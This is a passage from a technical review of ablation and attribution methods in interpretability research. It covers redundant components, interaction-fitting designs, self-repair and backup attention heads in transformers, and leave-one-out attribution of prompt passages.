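Their method runs noising and denoising in parallel and combines the results. In ACDC, it adds the two changes in KL divergence before comparing the sum with the threshold. To classify edges, they run the noising and denoising searches separately. An edge that only noising finds is labelled AND, one that only denoising finds is labelled OR, and one that both find is labelled ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, it contains ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these are mislabelled AND.

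They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the naming task. They removed one or two random edges into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each component, and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because noising had already missed those edges, as it would if removing one had little effect. Removing two edges is more informative.

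Redundancy should also make searches unstable, since searches from different starting points can keep different branches. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. With 1,000-edge circuits on the naming task, combining noising and denoising reduced the average disagreement by 21.8 edges for ACDC, 89.6 for the learned mask and 4.7 for the gradient method. The small reduction for the gradient method fits the theory, because a method that misses all OR branches can't keep different ones in different runs. Some of the reduction for the learned mask may come from averaging, since the combined version averages two masks, which usually makes noisy results more stable whether or not there are OR gates.

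Chen and colleagues also compared the naming circuit with earlier descriptions of what its components do. AND gates usually joined components with different functions. For instance, an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, needed signals from both a head that detects repeated words and one that looks at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. Experimenters can therefore start looking for a component's substitutes among those with the same known function.

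The number of OR gates is harder to interpret. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while the other two searches found far fewer OR edges, so these counts are not a reliable estimate of how much redundancy the network contains.

Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size, so completeness improved. Faithfulness generally did not, except with the gradient method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But their theory predicts this result, because adding a second OR branch cannot make a circuit more faithful if it already reproduces the output with one. Researchers who evaluate circuits only by faithfulness therefore have no reason to look for the second branch.

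The combined method can still miss A and B in the bridge prompt. Chen and colleagues analyse gates that connect directly to the output, but here the OR of A and B feeds an AND with C, so restoring A or B alone doesn't produce the answer while C is absent. A greedy search by restoration can succeed if it tries C first and leaves C in place even though the output doesn't change, because adding either A or B then produces the answer. If it tries A or B first, it identifies only C.

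### Removing several inputs together

Removing inputs in sets avoids some of these problems. The table gives the number of runs for 20 inputs, not counting the run with all inputs present. Inputs are "copies" if any one of them is enough to produce the output.

| Design | Runs for 20 inputs | Two copies | Five copies | A and B in the bridge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each input | 20 | missed | missed | missed |
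| Restore each input alone | 20 | found | found | missed |
| Remove each pair | 190 | found | missed | found |
| Run every subset | 1,048,576 | found | found | found |

An experimenter who has already removed each input separately can use the 190 pair removals to calculate every pair's interaction term $I_{ij}$, which is 1 for A and B. But if there is a third copy, removing any two leaves a working copy, so removing any pair appears to have no effect. Removing every triple takes another 1,140 runs. Finding five copies this way would require removing sets of five, of which there are 15,504.

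Running every subset, which statisticians call a *full factorial* design, gives the complete table of $v(S)$ and hence every dividend. At one run per second, this takes 12 days for 20 inputs, and each further input doubles the time. The design is practical for ten passages but not for the attention heads of a language model.

*Fractional factorial* designs run only a balanced part of the table. In *CUBE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) pair each run with another that includes exactly the inputs the first left out. For any three inputs, every combination of present and absent appears equally often. The design takes $2^{r+1}$ runs, where $2^r$ must exceed the number of inputs, so 20 inputs need 64 runs. The experimenter can use these runs to estimate all 20 average effects and all 190 average pair interactions.

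With only 64 runs, the experiment cannot estimate all 210 unknown effects separately. Some pairs are *aliased*, meaning that their interactions cannot be distinguished under the design. Any two pairs that share no input have a 1 in 29 chance of being aliased, so a given pair is aliased with about five of the 153 pairs that share no input with it. Kim and colleagues choose the design at random, which makes the estimates correct on average over many designs, but a single design can still attribute an interaction to the wrong pair. Repeating the experiment with a new random design is unlikely to produce the same mistake. They tested the method on models for tabular data, where it generally had lower error than several sampling methods, although a regression method did better at the largest numbers of runs.

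Averages over contexts also shrink as the number of copies grows. Two of five copies can substitute for each other only when the other three are absent, which happens in one eighth of all subsets. Their average interaction therefore has a magnitude of 1/8, compared with 1 for only two copies.

If the experimenter can guess which inputs do the same job, removing them as a group takes only one run, however many copies there are. The experimenter can group passages by similar wording and components by shared function. The method fails if the group omits even one working copy. A large joint effect does not prove redundancy, because a single important member could cause it. The experimenter needs to compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, and with the effect of removing a random group of the same size.

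*Backward elimination* requires no guess about which inputs are redundant. The experimenter removes the input with the smallest effect, measures the effects of the remaining inputs again and repeats. For 20 inputs this takes at most $20 + 19 + \dots + 1 = 210$ runs. In the bridge prompt, A and B both start with an effect of zero. If the experimenter removes A first, B's effect rises from 0 to 1 in the next round, which shows that A had masked B's effect. With five copies, the last copy's effect rises only after the other four have been removed.

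Like ACDC, backward elimination ends with one sufficient set, and which set that is depends on how the experimenter breaks ties. To look for alternatives, the experimenter can go back to the full set and remove one of the surviving inputs. If the output is still right, a second elimination finds another sufficient set. Identifying all five of a set of five copies this way takes five rounds.

### Random subsets and fitted models

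Another option is to keep or remove each input at random, run the system on many such subsets and fit a simple model to the results. *ContextCite* does this with prompts. Let $z_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, each with probability ½ and independently of the others. A linear model has the form

$$v(S) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i.$$

Because the $z_i$ are independent, the least-squares coefficient of each input does not depend on the others in the model. With enough data it is

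$$\beta_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v, z_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)} = \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_i = 0].$$

Every subset of the other inputs is equally likely in both averages, so the difference between the averages is the average change from adding $i$ to a random subset of the others, which is the Banzhaf value of $i$.

For the bridge prompt, the coefficients are therefore the Banzhaf values of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, with $\beta_0 = -1/4$. The model correctly predicts 1 for the full prompt, but it predicts 1/2 for C alone, where the true value is 0. It explains 11/15 (73%) of the variance. The rest comes from interactions, and without interaction terms the experimenter cannot tell whether A and B are substitutes or minor independent contributors.

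Random removal also rarely tests the model with every copy missing. If each input has a ½ chance of removal, all five copies disappear in only 1 run in 32. If the answer also requires C, the informative runs are those that keep C and remove all five copies, or 1 in 64. With 100 runs, about one experiment in five would contain no such run. Removing each input with a probability of 80% would raise the proportion to about 1 in 15, but the prompts would then be missing most of their text, and the coefficients would no longer be ordinary Banzhaf values.

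Each copy's Banzhaf value in this example is only 1/32. Many researchers fit the model with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, so all five copies could again score exactly zero.

### Sparse interactions in language models

Fitting interactions as well as single effects solves the problem in principle, but 20 inputs have more than a million possible interactions. Recent methods assume that only a few are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output as a Fourier series over subsets,

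$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

and search for the few sets $T$ with large coefficients $F(T)$. They choose which inputs to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message sent over a noisy line. Each batch of runs adds many coefficients together. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, changes in its sign across batches reveal which set it belongs to.

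Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients over dividends because dividends amplify noise. The dividend of a five-input set adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, its error is about 5.7 times that of a single run. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) mentions a method that finds $K$ large dividends using compute proportional to $nK\log n$, but Kang and colleagues report that this noise makes it fail in practice.

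SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to about 20. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, it predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. It also detected redundancy in a photograph of a dog, where different parts of the animal had negative interactions, meaning that their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

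The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. In film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one input from a top interaction were also among the strongest interactions. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, learn such patterns efficiently. ProxySPEX fits them to runs with randomly masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

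Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ inputs, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs and would be 170 to 690 for 20. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than the LASSO. With so few runs, SPEX mostly failed to beat the LASSO. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to remove from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering history questions. The resulting models were more accurate than those reduced using the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections.

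Trees do worse when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it, as with the parity of three bits. Copies do not have this problem, since all their subsets interact, but they violate the assumption that only a few interactions matter. Five copies produce 31 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/32. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes a more compact alternative that splits the output into AND and OR interactions, so that a single OR term can represent all five copies. Butler and colleagues give a formula for converting Fourier coefficients to OR terms.

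Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees to masked runs, but they extract the interactions with a faster exact method. They can then use the differences between predicted and actual outputs to estimate what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX and an established regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Trees may have an advantage on tabular data because the model under study is often made of trees, but the improvement also held for language and vision models.

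Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for missed effects when there are fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of up to $k$ inputs. With more inputs or larger interactions, the correction can add more random error than it removes.

A fitted model can be highly accurate on random masks without having found the copies. Suppose the answer requires C and any one of five copies. A model that uses only C is wrong only when C is present and every copy is absent, which is 1 run in 64. It explains 94% of the variance, so a researcher could easily accept it. To test for redundancy, the experimenter has to run the system on the subsets in which the suspected copies are all missing.

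### What to do with a score near zero

Suppose input $i$ has a leave-one-out effect near zero. These steps start with the cheapest tests:

1. Repeat the removal with a graded score such as log-odds and with a different replacement value. Use enough runs to detect the smallest effect of interest.
2. Add $i$ to a run with no other inputs. If the output improves, $i$ can contribute by itself, and something else probably compensates when it is missing. If nothing happens, continue, because $i$ may need a partner.
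3. List the inputs that might do the same job and remove them together with $i$. Compare the result with the sum of their single effects and with the removal of a random group of the same size.
4. If the output changes, put back only $i$ and leave its suspected substitutes out. If the output recovers, $i$ can do the job. For passage A, this means comparing C alone with A and C.
5. If there are no obvious substitutes, remove the other inputs one at a time, restoring any whose removal breaks the output, and test $i$ last. This takes one run per input. Repeat it in several random orders, because one order can miss a set in which $i$ is necessary.
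6. If the question justifies a few hundred or a few thousand more runs, fit a model with interactions to random subsets, then test its strongest candidates directly. If $i$ still has no effect, report which combinations the experiments covered.

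## Network components that compensate for an ablation

Later components can offset part of the loss from an ablation, which is called self-repair. The ablated component's leave-one-out effect is then smaller than the amount it had been adding to the output. Researchers agree that self-repair happens but disagree about whether spare components replace the missing contribution or other components stop counteracting a signal that is no longer there.

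### Direct and total effects

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream* for each position in a text. Every component reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads copy information from other positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons, process each position separately. At the end, the model rescales the sum and converts it into a logit for every possible next token.

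The final stream is a sum, so the correct token's logit is also a sum if the rescaling stays fixed. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to that logit. A leave-one-out effect is a total effect, so it also includes how later components respond to the removal. It is positive when the removal lowers the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

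$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. An experimenter replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is $-0.5$. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The head's leave-one-out effect is 0.2, less than half of its direct effect.

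Self-repair is a net figure, so gains and losses in later components can cancel. Some components may do worse without information from the ablated head, and if one loses 0.3 while another gains 0.3, self-repair is zero. When a head has a positive direct effect and self-repair is negative, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

The first known case came from GPT-2 small, in which Wang and colleagues (2022) identified the heads that supply the missing name in the naming task. Three *name-mover heads* help write the right name to the output, and eight *backup name movers* contribute more when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, while the combined direct effect of the backups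 rises from 0.57 to 1.68. This resembles preemption, except that the backups were already contributing before the ablation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks that have backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that stops just before naming the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

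"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The expected drop was at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes that effect and may damage later layers as well. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to increase its own direct effect. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many later MLP layers lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

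In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, almost all of which came from MLP layers. Self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2. It remains unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break components, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

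Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and made similar measurements in other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, since ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit on average.

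The repair was also erratic. Across 5,000 tokens, the repair of the same head ranged from very little to more than its direct effect, and at that upper end the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the ablation would change the model's prediction. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues found is therefore an average for one kind of prompt, and experimenters cannot use it to correct individual scores. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is less of a problem when searching for circuits, because the most important components have far larger effects than the rest and stand out even after losing a good part of their score. Errors mainly affect components near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit, because some get more repair than others.

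### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. Part of it turned out to come from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $L$ the direction that raises the right token's logit, and $S$ the scaling factor, which is proportional to the length of $r$. Then

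$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot L}{S}.$$

Consider a head so late in the network that no other component can respond to its ablation. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the scaling factor from $S$ to $S'$. With direct effects measured at the original scale, $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta H \cdot L / S$, and the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H) \cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big).$$

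Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda report:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ as well leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big).$$

If the ablation shortens the residual stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the rescaling enlarges everything that the other components wrote. Even a small rescaling can produce noticeable self-repair because it multiplies the entire remaining logit. If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, self-repair is $0.02 \times 14.5 = 0.29$ and the logit falls by only 0.21. This nearly matches the earlier example, although no other component has changed its output. The rescaling also enlarges the logits of competing tokens, but a lead of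 10 logits still grows by 0.2.

Ablations tend to reduce the norm of the residual stream because components' outputs often point in similar directions, especially when several components predict the same token. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head of a small Pythia model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scaling factor fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. In those cases, the leave-one-out effect has the wrong sign as an estimate of the head's contribution.

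Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair, but their calculation divides LayerNorm's contribution by the head's direct effect rather than by the total self-repair. It also uses only the tokens with the largest direct effects and caps each ratio between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They describe the result as an indication that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. An experimenter can remove this source of repair by holding LayerNorm's scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

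### A spare component or a missing opponent

Rescaling explains only part of the effect, so later components must also change what they write. They could do so in two quite different ways. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 70% of that amount. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction. Alternatively, the later component could be a backup that adds nothing until the early one fails and then supplies 70% of the missing amount. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a toy model in which the compensation is complete. With an early component that adds 1.0, the two cases look like this:

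| | Later component is a backup | Later component is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both intact | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Output without the early component | 0.7 | 0 |
| Output without the later component | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of the early component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out effect of the later component | 0 | −0.7 |
| Joint effect | 1.0 | 0.3 |

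The early component has a direct effect of 1.0 in both columns, and ablating it lowers the output by 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7 in both. The interaction term, the joint effect minus the two leave-one-out effects, is also 0.7 in both. But the score of 0.3 should be interpreted differently in each case. With a backup, the network needs one of the two components for its entire output, so 0.3 badly understates how much the output depends on them. With an opponent, the early component never raised the output by more than 0.3 on balance, so the direct effect of 1.0 is misleading. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by also ablating the later component, alone and together with the early one.

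Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that oppose a head's effect and do so less once the head is ablated. In the last MLP layer of a small Pythia model, the neuron that compensated most for an ablated head usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. A few neurons could account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In the small Pythia model, the neurons that compensated varied by prompt, and none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also made small changes that partly cancelled out, so opposing neurons are unlikely to be the full explanation.

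### Looking for backups after the failure

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) assumes that backups exist and asks how to find them. Its proof that single ablations can miss them rests on a simple construction. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary component works and 0 after its ablation, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless the experimenter ablates it. The output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

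When $q = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $b$, so ablating the backup changes nothing, and the output's sensitivity to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. An irrelevant component that also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula has the same ablation effect and sensitivity. When $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the entire output, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

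The method therefore measures each candidate twice. Let $P$ be the set of primary components and $z_M$ the logits after the ablation of a set $M$. The score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across all possible tokens, weighted by their original probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has no variance and therefore doesn't count, which is right because it leaves the probabilities alone. Components that matter equally before and after the primary ablation score zero, so general importance does not make a component look like a backup. Each candidate needs two ablation runs per prompt, and scoring all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 48 prompts took six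 minutes on one graphics processor.

On the naming task, this score separated the eight known backups from the other candidate heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring candidates only after the primary ablation gave 0.758, so the improvement comes largely from comparing the two states. The ranking still contains false alarms. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, and the average precision, which is more sensitive to errors near the top of the list, was 0.557.

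To check whether any comparable damage would expose the same backup heads, the experimenters drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, which is no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding LayerNorm's scaling factors fixed raised the main result to 0.983, so LayerNorm's rescaling did not cause it.

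A further experiment tested whether the selected heads compensate for the ablation. After ablating the name movers, the experimenters froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond. The margin between the two names fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a wide spread between runs.

The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across twelve tests involving four types of head, the score agreed in direction with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated text helped more than adding random heads. Adding the selected heads helped more than adding the next heads of the same type, a stronger control, in five of the eight models.

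The method also requires the experimenter to specify the primary components. Earlier research had identified the name movers, but for an unfamiliar behaviour, single ablations may miss the primary components too if their backups work well. Direct effects can suggest candidates, since a name mover has a large direct effect however well its backups work. However, they don't reveal a primary component that affects the output only through other components.

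### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that compensating components counteract the ablated one all the time, and that an ablation only releases this opposition rather than switching anything on. A single ablation cannot test this claim because it compares only two states, and a component that switches on at some point can show the same rise as one that responds in proportion to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the damage in steps.

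In the main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs in one fact and has the opposite answer. In four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons were identified as the *core* of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total preference for the right answers.

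Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, $m$ the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a *dose* of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and $-1$ when the neuron takes the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2(2 - 0)/(-2) = -2$, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. Mean ablation with an average of 2 gives a dose of 0, but for another pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same average gives a dose of $-5$. The same ablation method can therefore give different doses on different prompts. In the paper's data, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

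At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later neurons, and comparable directions in the weights, contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they swapped a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded the loss. They found that the contribution $E_r$ of a direction $r$ approximately follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

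as long as the dose stays between $-1$ and 1. The term $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that does not depend on the core. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, they call the direction a *counterweight*, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A positive slope makes it a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

One late neuron in the Mistral model shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its slope and its own contribution are both about $-0.40$, so it contributes $-0.80$ in the intact model, $-0.40$ at a dose of 0 and nothing at a dose of $-1$. An ablation that brings the dose to 0 therefore raises its contribution by 0.40 logits. A study of self-repair would record this as compensation, although the neuron's contribution still counts against the right answer.

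Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions describe a selected group, because they only tested directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, where they swapped the activations of two name movers between sentences with the names exchanged. Of the ten other heads of the known circuit that lie in later layers, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The steepest slope, $-0.89$, belonged to a head that earlier research had identified as suppressing the name the model is about to produce. The next steepest was $-0.13$, for one of the backup heads.

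The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at three doses and used it to predict the contributions at two doses in between, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about one-sixth the squared error on the new measurements. The line therefore shows that responses are smooth and nearly proportional within this range, but other smooth curves would pass the same test. Beyond a dose of $-1$, most responses level off. The GPT-2 result is also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the intact model's data, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head that the intervention could not reach newly qualified.

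In these experiments, LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's estimate because deleting a component's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping an activation for its partner's may not.

### Where the accounts conflict

If a name mover has a small leave-one-out effect because backups compensate for its removal, the score understates how much the network would depend on it if the backups failed. A backup's own score may also be near zero, which is not evidence that it plays no role, so the experimenter has to repeat the measurement with the name movers ablated. If counterweights are responsible instead, the score correctly measures the name mover's net effect for a particular change in its output, but another ablation method might change that output by a different amount and so give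 a different score. Counterweights should also be detectable in the intact network, because they already influence its output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements on the intact model can fail, but its proof does not cover the weights that connect components. Ahmad and colleagues used those weights, so the two papers do not contradict each other on this last point. Across their four models, the alignment between what the core writes and what a later direction reads had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. The alignment did not predict the slope's sign, so it could not distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

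The backups in GPT-2 fit neither description perfectly. Their combined direct effect in the intact model is 0.57, so they are not dormant, contrary to the proof's assumption. "Opposition" is also an odd word for what they do, because as a group they already support the right name. A negative slope shows only that a head's contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible mechanism. When they gave backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. The name movers may therefore write a signal that the name has already been moved, which keeps the backups' activity low. Such a connection would exist before any ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues claim, and the backups would still be able to replace the name movers when those fail.

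The name-suppressing head is a better example of a true opponent. The score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* separates clear cases of the two types, because a backup's effect grows after the primary ablation while an opponent's shrinks. It is less reliable for a component that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it. If the later support is stronger than the earlier opposition, the component gets a positive score, as a backup does.

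Ahmad and colleagues say that their account would be refuted by a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model but becomes active under ablation. Their swap might miss such a component if it responds only to the absence of any name. At a dose of $-1$, the name movers write the wrong name at full strength, and at 0 they still write whatever the two sentences have in common. The obvious candidates are two heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups, because neither showed a measurable response to the swap.

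A more direct test would reduce the output of all three name movers to zero in small steps, with the LayerNorm factors held fixed, and record each backup's contribution at every step. If the contribution rises in proportion from the first step, the backup responds to the name movers even when they are intact. If it stays flat and then rises sharply, the backup responds only after their output has dropped far enough. The answer may well differ between heads, and a single mechanism for all self-repair seems unlikely given the erratic results on ordinary text.

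### Redundancy without a response

Components can also replace each other without any of them changing its output. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers from scratch to sort or reverse lists of whole numbers. Each transformer had four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists had eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if the entire list was right.

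Ye compared two rankings of the components, by average gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. Ye called components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation "gradient bloats". On the sorting task, ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average over ten training runs, while ablating them jointly reduced it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average single loss rather than by the sum of the single losses. Ye does not state clearly how many components each joint ablation removed, but the paper's counts imply an average of 3.5 such attention heads per model. If their effects were additive, the predicted loss would be about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. Some of the remaining excess may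 arise because Ye picked components partly for their small individual effects, and some because the scoring counts a list with one misplaced number as completely wrong.

Ye concludes that these components compensate for one another. However, most of the heads in the group are in the same layer and read the same residual stream before any of them writes to it, so ablating one cannot change what the others in that layer write. If these heads perform the same function, they already do so in parallel in the intact model, and any component that adjusts to the ablation must be in a later layer. Freezing later components would therefore not reveal this redundancy, but ablating the heads together does.

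The result varied widely between training runs. In one model, the single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation reduced it by only 14. In another, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. An engineer using leave-one-out scores to shrink the second model would have had good reason to remove those components first.

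## Attributing an answer to passages in the prompt

Context attribution applies leave-one-out to a prompt. An experimenter saves the model's response to the full prompt, then deletes one passage. The passage's score is the resulting drop in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the saved response.

Suppose the model answers the bridge question with the single word "Linz". With all three passages in the prompt, the word has a probability of 0.95. Deleting A lowers this to 0.94, deleting B to 0.93 and deleting C to 0.05. The scores are about 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 2.94 for C. If deleting A and B together lowers the probability to 0.10, their joint effect is 2.25, about 70 times the sum of their separate scores.

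The saved response can also make a passage redundant. *ContextCite* lets an experimenter attribute one statement in a response by scoring only that statement's tokens, with the earlier part of the response left in place. Suppose the response is "Ilse Brandt designed the bridge. She came from Linz." When the experimenter scores the second sentence, the first one still identifies the engineer. Deleting both A and B may then barely change the second sentence's probability, although the model needed one of them to write the first. Scoring the whole response avoids this problem because deleting both passages makes the first sentence less probable.

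*ContextCite* also distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for passages that support it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage contributed to the statement without supporting it. A and B both support the statement that Brandt designed the bridge, even if the model used only one of them.

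### Why prompts repeat themselves

Many systems search a document collection and add the results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search selects passages that resemble the question, so the passages often resemble each other. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues note in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) that retrieved documents frequently overlap. Some are copies, syndicated articles or light rewrites of one original.

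Sengupta and colleagues list further sources of repetition. Prompt templates restate instructions, conversations return to earlier points, and an agent's memory may hold the same information several times. Developers sometimes add such duplicates deliberately to make a system more reliable, but the duplicates also make its answers harder to attribute.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

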